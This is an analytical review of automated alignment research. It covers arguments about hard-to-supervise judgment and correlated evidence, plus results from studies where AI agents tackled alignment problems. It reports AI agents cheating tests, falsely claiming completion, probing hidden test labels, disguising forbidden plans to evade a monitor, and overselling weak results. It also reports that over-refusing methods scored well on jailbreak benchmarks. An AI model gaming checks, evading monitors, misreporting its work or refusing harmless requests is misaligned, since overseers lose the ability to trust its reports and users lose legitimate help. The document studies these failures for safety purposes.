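The worry about automated alignment research usually combines three predictions, and any one of them could be true without the others.

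Agents trained on checkable tasks may be weaker at fuzzy research, but only if their skills transfer incompletely and developers don't make up the difference with other training. The experiments on open-ended work did find incomplete transfer, but they measured chat and writing rather than research judgment. Even an agent that is much worse at interpreting experiments than at running them could still interpret them better than the people it works for.

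Another risk is that people will give agents mostly easily verified work. This could happen even if skills learned on such work transferred perfectly to harder-to-verify tasks, because a manager who can't tell a good interpretation from a bad one can't find out whether the agent is good at interpretation. Current experiments tend to use easily verified work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, covers only alignment tasks that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure.

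Giving agents the easily verified tasks can be reasonable. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested giving measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and people could keep the tasks that are hard to verify. This becomes a problem if human judgment is the scarce resource. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that it already is, because AI is rapidly automating technical execution while the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. If agents ran ten times as many experiments but no more people interpreted them, each result would get a tenth of the attention.

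The remaining prediction is that capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, will speed up more than alignment research because its results are easier to measure. This requires crisp tasks to take up a larger share of the time in capabilities research, and fuzzy tasks to limit the overall speedup. Suppose that crisp tasks take 80% of the time in capabilities research and 50% in alignment research, and that agents do them ten times as fast but don't help with fuzzy tasks. Capabilities research would then go 3.6 times as fast as before, and alignment research 1.8 times. Even if crisp tasks took no time, the speedups would be only 5 and 2 times. If agents did crisp tasks ten times as fast and fuzzy tasks twice as fast, the speedups would be 5.6 and 3.3 times, which is a smaller relative gap. Nobody has measured these shares, and capabilities research also has plenty of fuzzy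 tasks.

If people keep doing the hard-to-verify tasks themselves, it matters less that agents are bad at them. It is more dangerous if agents take over those tasks because their work looks good.

### Convincing research that is wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines that case. It describes AI development as a series of agents, in which Agent N works with people to study its successor, Agent N+1. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People delegate more of the research at each step.

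Bowkis and colleagues worry that this plan could produce research that convinces everyone but is wrong. They set aside sabotage by assuming that the first agent isn't scheming. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because developers would at least know that they had failed.

It would come from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People tend to be wrong in the same direction on these tasks, so asking more people doesn't help. People can judge many other fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, it is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one reliably, so their judgments can be used to train a model.

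Bowkis and colleagues say alignment has at least two important tasks of this kind. One is deciding what a safe test shows about behaviour in situations too dangerous to stage. The other is combining many uncertain results into a single assessment. In a footnote they add steering a body of research, which includes judging whether a direction is worth pursuing.

Their evidence that people are bad at such judgments comes from the history of science. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct the error because later experiments exposed it. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because acting on an overoptimistic assessment means deploying the system. The example shows that experts can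 share a mistake for decades, but not that alignment researchers are sharing one now or that their judgment is flawed on the particular questions a safety assessment would raise.

The crisp tasks have this problem too. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Each choice is small, but together they affect whether the experiment is valid. Someone who delegates only crisp work may therefore delegate a lot of judgment without noticing.

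### Why do errors collect where reviewers miss them?

Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent writes 100 research reports. Ten contain a coding mistake, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten others contain a subtle mistake of interpretation, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find ten errors and miss ten, nine of which are mistakes of interpretation.

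Training then penalises whatever the reviewers catch. If coding mistakes fall to one in 100 reports and mistakes of interpretation stay at ten, reviewers will find about two errors, four-fifths fewer than before, but will still miss about nine, close to the earlier number. This can happen without a hidden objective, because the agent has only learned from the penalties it received.

The research in this example does get better overall, and human researchers also learn what their reviewers object to. Bowkis and colleagues need the stronger claim that undetected errors will be harder to find in agents' research than in people's. They expect agents to be optimised for approval more heavily than people are, and they give several further reasons:

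- Agents make mistakes that people don't think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under test what the experiment is about.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may have to rush.
- Aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.
- Agents may eventually design the measures that other agents optimise, so that a flaw in one measure spreads through all the research that uses it.

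Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own reports as evidence that agents already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that, in his experience, AI systems also oversell their work and play down problems in ordinary use, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

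But these are all errors that somebody caught. They show that agents will mislead people when the honest answer is "I couldn't do it", but they don't show how many errors get past careful review. To estimate that, someone would have to plant known errors in a set of papers and see how many the reviewers find, which is one of the experiments Bowkis and colleagues propose.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

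An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how language models behave, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

As an invented example, suppose the developers initially think there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each of ten papers reports a test that a non-scheming agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so if Agent N+1 passes them all, the estimated chance that it is scheming falls from 20% to about 0.02%.

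Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. A scheming agent then has just over a 10% chance of passing all ten, and the risk after ten passes is about 2.5%, a hundred times the first estimate. More tests of the same kind hardly help, since the risk is 3.1% after five passes and still 2.4% after a thousand. Only a test of the theory itself could lower it much further.

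Human research has the same weakness, since people in a field share methods and assumptions. Agents make it worse when they are copies of one model or learned from the same data and reward model. Some of what they share is easy to see, such as a technique used in two papers, but some may be unknown. A developer could have an agent pick out a few key papers and assess only those, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

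This is the strongest part of the argument, because it needs no assumption about how good the agents are. It does not establish how much more correlated agents' research would be than people's. If the 10% in the example were 1%, the risk after ten papers would be about 0.3%.

### Two ways to train judgment

Training an agent on people's approval can't teach it a task that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues identify two alternatives, generalisation and scalable oversight, and find an unsolved problem in each.

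Generalisation means training on a task that people can supervise and relying on transfer to one they can't. In one example, an agent is trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can later design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Both tasks seem to require the same understanding of models. But if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. The developers wouldn't find out, because they can't measure transfer without a way to grade those experiments.

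Some people, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, have suggested that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that are harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues reply that language models' skill at writing doesn't support this, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and models probably learned it from human feedback or their own criticism. The earlier results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are limited in a similar way, since even complete transfer from mathematics to chat would be transfer to a task that people can supervise.

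Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. A protocol might break a question into smaller ones that a person can answer, or have two agents debate and have a person settle the point that decides the debate. But some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. "How relevant is this experiment to whether Agent N+1 is scheming?" is a smaller question than "Is Agent N+1 scheming?", but experts could disagree about it just as much. Breaking up a question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues regard whether they do as an open question for alignment research.

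The answers then have to be combined. In debate, a claim breaks down into a chain of deductions, so the answers combine by logic. In a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities, and the ten papers show what can happen when someone treats them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols have no satisfactory method for combining them. Their argument doesn't rule out a better protocol, and methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help.

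### Alignment has no safe final test

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) gives a reason why capabilities research might speed up more than alignment research. Griffin wrote the note for colleagues at the same institute and says that little in it is new. He compares tasks by how directly and how safely people can observe the outcome. For example, giving an untested drug to patients shows its effects directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show how it affects a person.

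For economically useful skills, he thinks a developer can move along this scale gradually. An agent could learn to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, and then a whole company. The risks grow at each step, but a company irresponsible enough to take even the last one would get some feedback. This feedback can also help with fuzzy tasks. It is hard to say what makes a document about company culture good, but a good one might eventually raise profits. Similarly, a good idea in capabilities research should eventually raise a benchmark score.

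Griffin argues that the success of automated capabilities research can be measured safely, even if the resulting system is unsafe. Alignment research can't end with an equivalent measurement, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the weights. The safe substitutes are weak. One of the most obvious is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which concentrates errors where reviewers miss them.

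The argument is strong for systems that could do irreversible harm the first time they fail, but weaker for the systems that come before them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to state their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, what developers learn from one may apply to the next.

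Griffin says his argument depends on this disagreement and on another about how much today's experimental work reveals about superhuman systems. One commenter on his note replied that progress so far has been rapid but continuous. That is reassuring about the size of the steps, but small steps could still add up to a change in kind, such as an agent becoming able to recognise and defeat the tests.

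Griffin also doubts that "as fast as" is quite the right comparison. Alignment research has to solve the problem for each level of capability before systems at that level exist. If the problem turned out to be small, alignment research could do this while moving much more slowly than capabilities research.

### Do human researchers already work under the streetlight?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compares most of his field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. If he is right, researchers began drifting toward measurable work long before AI agents arrived.

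His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers to the field, Alice and Bob. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. Bob takes on an easier problem and gets results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, even if nobody thinks his problem is more important than Alice's.

This effect could be strong. Suppose equal numbers of people start on easy and hard problems every year, and that 80% of those on easy problems continue to the next year, compared with 30% of those on hard ones. Eventually, about 78% of the field would be working on easy problems. This resembles the gate in the earlier model of a proposer, except that here who continues depends on funding and morale.

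Wentworth adds that people turn away from a hard problem when they see no way to start, and find a justification afterwards. One justification he lists is that work on today's AI will produce systems that can solve the harder problems later, which is close to the plan Leike described.

But Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He also concedes that, on his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. A critical review posted under the essay says that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible focus on problems where progress is possible. The selection model can't settle this disagreement, because it predicts that researchers will cluster on easy problems whether or not those problems matter.

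The charge matters for automated alignment research mainly because agents learn from human research and human reviewers. If both favour work with tangible results, agents will probably favour it too, even if their reward is neutral between crisp and fuzzy tasks.

### Can empirical research help to automate the rest?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data and predicts new results. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, as in philosophy.

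He classes much of alignment research as normal science. One example is the discovery that a language model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways. That finding needed interpreting, but other researchers can test the predictions that follow from the interpretations. People have a good record of judging work like this in physics and biology. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists, since they can look inside the models they study and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

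So "fuzzy" covers two rather different situations. Interpreting an experiment is fuzzy, but later tests will often expose a wrong interpretation. A judgment about whether an untested superintelligence is safe can't be corrected this way before someone has to act on it. Carlsmith's argument is strong for the first situation, and most of what Bowkis and colleagues say concerns the second.

Carlsmith replies that automated empirical researchers could develop better ways to evaluate conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, could then use the model to try to reproduce those results. Automated researchers could run many experiments of this kind to find out which forms of oversight work. They could also train a model on problems at one level of difficulty,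 see whether it does well at the next level, and use the pattern to predict how it will do on problems that nobody can grade.

This approach addresses the complaint that nobody can measure transfer to hard-to-supervise tasks, because it uses tasks that are hard for the people in the experiment but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose very similar experiments. Nobody has yet tested transfer from questions with hidden answers to questions whose answers nobody knows. Specialists can settle what counts as a correct result in string theory, but there are no such specialists for a safety assessment, and the method that works best for physicists may fail when everyone shares the same mistake.

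Carlsmith is also aiming for an AI system that does alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts, which is a more modest goal than a superintelligence that people can trust. This should make evaluation easier, since people already judge research at this level. But they judge it partly by who did it. They can usually assume that a colleague is trying to get things right, and they have less reason to assume this of an agent trained for approval.

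Carlsmith concedes that he expects some conceptual research to be necessary on the way to a safe superintelligence, and that even a safety case for the automated researcher itself is partly a conceptual project. He is reassured that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve similar evaluation problems in other sciences, but those solutions could arrive too late. A flawed safety case could also do far more harm than a flawed capabilities experiment, which results only in a failed training run. In a later reply to commenters, he agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters and that there are reasons to expect alignment research to be harder to automate.

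### Does truth-seeking carry over?

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, replies more directly in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), one of the plans Bowkis and colleagues based their sketch on. He suggests that truth-seeking may generalise from questions people can check to questions they can't. If an agent gets better at predicting experiments because it has learned to weigh evidence, it should weigh evidence the same way when nobody knows the answer. Training on checkable tasks would then also make the agent better at fuzzy ones.

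The agent might learn to say what experts would say instead of finding the truth, and earn nearly the same reward. Suppose experts are right about 95 of every 100 training questions. An agent that says what experts would say scores 95, and one that finds the truth scores up to 100. A few mistakes by the second agent could easily hide the difference. On a hard-to-supervise task, where experts are systematically wrong, the two agents would mostly disagree, and the first would look better to the experts.

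A verifier has an advantage over human approval on the five questions that experts get wrong, because it rewards the true answer instead of the experts' mistake. A developer could add more questions like these, such as experiments whose results surprised the people who ran them. Training on checkable tasks might therefore prepare a model for research judgment better than training on human preferences would, which is roughly the opposite of the streetlight worry.

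That advantage depends on the reward. A safety assessment should report uncertainty, but the usual verifier gives no credit for admitting it. Developers can fix this on checkable questions by asking for probabilities and scoring them against what happened. They would have to assume that the resulting caution carries over to a question such as "Is Agent N+1 scheming?", because no checkable question can fully test that.

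## What have AI agents achieved in alignment research so far?

AI agents have done well on alignment problems that come with a scoring metric. In two studies by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, agents beat human researchers' results within days. When another group gave agents open-ended research questions, the agents completed the engineering but wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected.

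### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels. This stands in for a problem people may face when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

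The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and M is its accuracy with the method under test, then

PGR = (M − W) / (S − W)

With W at 60% and S at 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

In the main task, the models predicted which of two chat responses people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Given the accuracies above, these PGRs correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. However, the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people would in a week of eight-hour days, and they could invent methods instead of tuning old ones.

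Wen and colleagues chose the problem because it is "outcome-gradable", which they say most current alignment research is not. They want agents to take over well-specified problems so people have more time for vague and risky ones, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would divide the work.

The methods worked only partly in other settings. The best one also worked for judging mathematics answers and computer programs, while a second worked for mathematics but failed on programs. Wen and colleagues also tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences badly, since they tried only one way, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

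The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer is often right, so they could label answers without learning anything from the weak model. R-Zero relies on the same regularity. For programs, they wrote and ran tests. They also worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, their score of 0.97 probably reflects some fitting to the test set.

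Even a PGR obtained honestly needs correct labels to compute S and M. Hard-to-supervise tasks lack these labels, so a method would have to be developed on tasks that have them and then transferred. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution would let researchers tackle problems without a gradable outcome. The weak result in production suggests that methods may be difficult to transfer even between two tasks that people can grade.

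### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on a wider range of problems, covering ten kinds of bad behaviour that included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is reading). For each behaviour, they chose a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

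Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent did the following:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short description of a training method.
2. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.
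3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result for all five agents to see.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves. If the untrained model gets 0.6 out of 1 and the trained model gets 0.8, the method scores 50%. The program combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that scores 90% on one and 10% on another gets 30% overall, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero overall. The program also rejects a method if the trained model does clearly worse on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

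For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents. The table shows how much of the headroom the best method closed on the visible benchmarks, and what the hidden benchmark tests.

| Failure | Headroom closed | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New situations that reward deceiving |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent using software tools |
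| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of attacks |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Questions about a different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from a benchmark used in the search |
| Hallucination | 40% | Whether a summary fits its source |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback from a user with a false premise |

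The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks differ much more from the visible ones than others do. For example, new games from the same benchmark are a milder test than moving from short prompts to an agent using tools. Methods selected with the help of the hidden benchmarks also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then ran conversational audits with a tool called Petri, in which one model invents a situation and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. A judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. These results are the best evidence in the study that the methods change behaviour, because nobody used the audits to choose among the methods.

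### How much depends on the choice of benchmarks?

The agents' success depended on having several benchmarks to improve at once. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the headroom on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

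They repeated this for jailbreaks with three larger teams, each working on a different benchmark. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but almost none of it carried over to other benchmarks. A model can also do well on harmful requests by refusing everything. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for methods that didn't. Without a separate check on refusals, the methods that refused too much would have looked like the best ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

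Further optimisation against a good set of benchmarks may also stop helping. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for two failures by their benchmark scores and audited four from each ranking. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audit (lower is safer), a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The top methods therefore did little or no better in the audits than those from the middle. This could be because the later methods fit the benchmarks more closely than the behaviour, or because the easy gains come first. Four methods per failure are too few to tell.

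The methods probably also weakened instruction following. Scores for it fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability allowed these drops because, with 200 test prompts, it reliably detects only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be noise, but noise is a less likely explanation for drops in all ten cases. A developer who cared about instruction following would want a stricter check before using the methods.

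### Agents and experienced researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, had written a paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

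This result is weaker than it sounds, for reasons Chen and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The human researchers submitted written plans and couldn't revise them after seeing how they performed. The plan for the best human idea on deception describes its settings as starting values to tune, but nobody tuned them. Because the score is a geometric mean, an untested plan that misses on one benchmark scores zero overall. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

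The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would still be about 8 points above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find, rather than as a direct contest between agents and people. This arrangement also saves money, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150.

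They also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and both sets did about equally well. They suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems fair for the choice of training method, but people had already decided which failures to work on, selected the benchmarks and inspected examples from each, so the agents' score already reflected a good deal of human judgment.

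Wen and colleagues found that looser guidance helped. A team of nine agents, each given a different, vaguely worded direction, improved faster and finished higher than a team without directions, whose agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own labels. Giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse.

Chen and colleagues tried a similar remedy by giving five agents five different human ideas about jailbreaks. At the start, the agents' methods were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across about 3.7 families. By the second half of the run, that number had fallen to about 1.3, the same as for teams that started from one idea or none. R-Zero's questions narrowed similarly. Convergence may be harmless if the agents have found the best approach, and the scores did keep rising. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods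 that a model judge found surprising, the new winner did much better on the power-seeking audit but worse on the sycophancy audit.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a powerful model improved a much weaker one. Automated alignment research would eventually need weaker models to improve stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method.

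In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

The comparison is tilted toward the agent's solution, though. Sonnet 5 searched for the data that did best on Petri audits of these ten failures, and the 65% and 72% come from the same kind of audit. Anthropic's own training also has to address problems outside the ten. And the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which models normally go through before release.

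### Attempted cheating

Chen and colleagues had a model read the record of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In ten, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan (some attempts count twice). Only one of the cheating attempts reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

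The low rate of 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also confirmed the flagged cases, so both the agents and the check could miss cheating that the model doesn't classify as such. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

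### A research question without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that no program could grade. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each paper, they gave an agent the central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs and the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because they had spent months on the same question, they could judge the work in more detail than an ordinary reviewer.

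The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One paper did best on originality, with 3 out of 4, and the agents proposed research directions much like those the researchers had followed.

Both agents went wrong after that. They tested their ideas on small, handmade or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the authors would later raise, but the agents added caveats to the paper instead of redesigning the experiments. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

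These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did well on the ten alignment failures, so the contrast isn't due to one study using an older model. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software for running agents, produced nearly all the same problems. The studies also set very different standards, because a method can beat an untrained model without being good enough for a leading conference. Still, the results fit a difference between the two kinds of work. An agent improving a benchmark score learns within about an hour whether its latest idea worked, while an agent with an open question has to decide for itself what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach.

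That supports the prediction that agents are worse at fuzzy research than at crisp research, but it doesn't show that training on checkable tasks is the cause. Deciding when an approach has failed might be harder for people as well as agents, and no human team attempted these questions in six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The questions came from AI research generally, so the results apply to alignment only by analogy.

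AI agents have had a few successes with open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues mention an AI system that had three papers reviewed for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. They put little weight on such results because peer review is noisy and developers don't have to report how many papers failed. When NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, a second committee would have rejected about half of those accepted.

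Conceptual alignment work is even less like the scored tasks that agents can practise on. TASTE, the benchmark of paired proposals for safety experiments, comes closer to conceptual work. But recognising the better proposal is easier than thinking of it, and a benchmark limited to pairs that people agree on may leave out the questions that most need good judgment.

### What do Anthropic's own figures add?

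Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) offers the R&D Automation Index as a measure of how much agents contribute to everyday research inside a company, which experiments can't show. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

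The 26% index isn't enough to tell whether Claude leads mostly crisp work. If crisp tasks made up 65% of the total and Claude led 40% of them and none of the fuzzy ones, the index would be 26%, which would fit the worry about automated alignment research. The index would also be 26% if Claude led 26% of each kind, which would count against that worry.

In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven work. Measured by computing power, safety work was therefore about twice as likely to be AI-driven as the company's research in general. That doesn't fit the simple view that agents speed up capabilities research without speeding up safety research. However, the figures cover only one week, and Anthropic points out that safety research can take a lot of people's time without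 using much computing power. The figures also don't show which safety tasks the agents did, so all of that 12% could have gone to benchmarks.

Outsiders have had difficulty checking what AI agents have achieved overall. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both assessments cover AI research as a whole, not alignment in particular.

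### Drift, or a sensible place to start?

In both Anthropic studies, the researchers chose their problems partly because a program can grade the results, which is design drift in the sense used earlier. But they had reasons beyond convenience. Chen and colleagues argue that measurable failures are comparatively safe to automate, because researchers can judge a fix by its benchmark score, which a persuasive but wrong report can't change. Agents that still occasionally cheat and oversell weak results should probably start with such failures, so the choice looks to me more like sensible sequencing than drift.

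Sequencing requires a second step, however, and there is little sign of one yet. Between the two studies, the checks became much better, going from a single score to several benchmarks, a hidden test and audits, but the problems didn't become harder to measure. There is also no record of whether people spend the time they save on the vaguer work that Wen and colleagues want them to do. Two studies with overlapping teams, published within months of each other, are too few to establish a trend either way.

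Kirgis and colleagues list 12 notable experiments in automated AI research under automatic verification and three under human review, which gives a rough idea of the wider field. But they chose the examples themselves, and a list made at one time can't show whether the balance is changing.

Chen and colleagues give reasons why alignment research could run out of measurable problems. New or rare failures have no benchmarks, so agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment far slower than a 30-minute training run. They think alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

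Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck will move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Designing evaluations is fuzzy work, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. The prompt-injection team's method, for example, would have looked successful if judged by its single benchmark.
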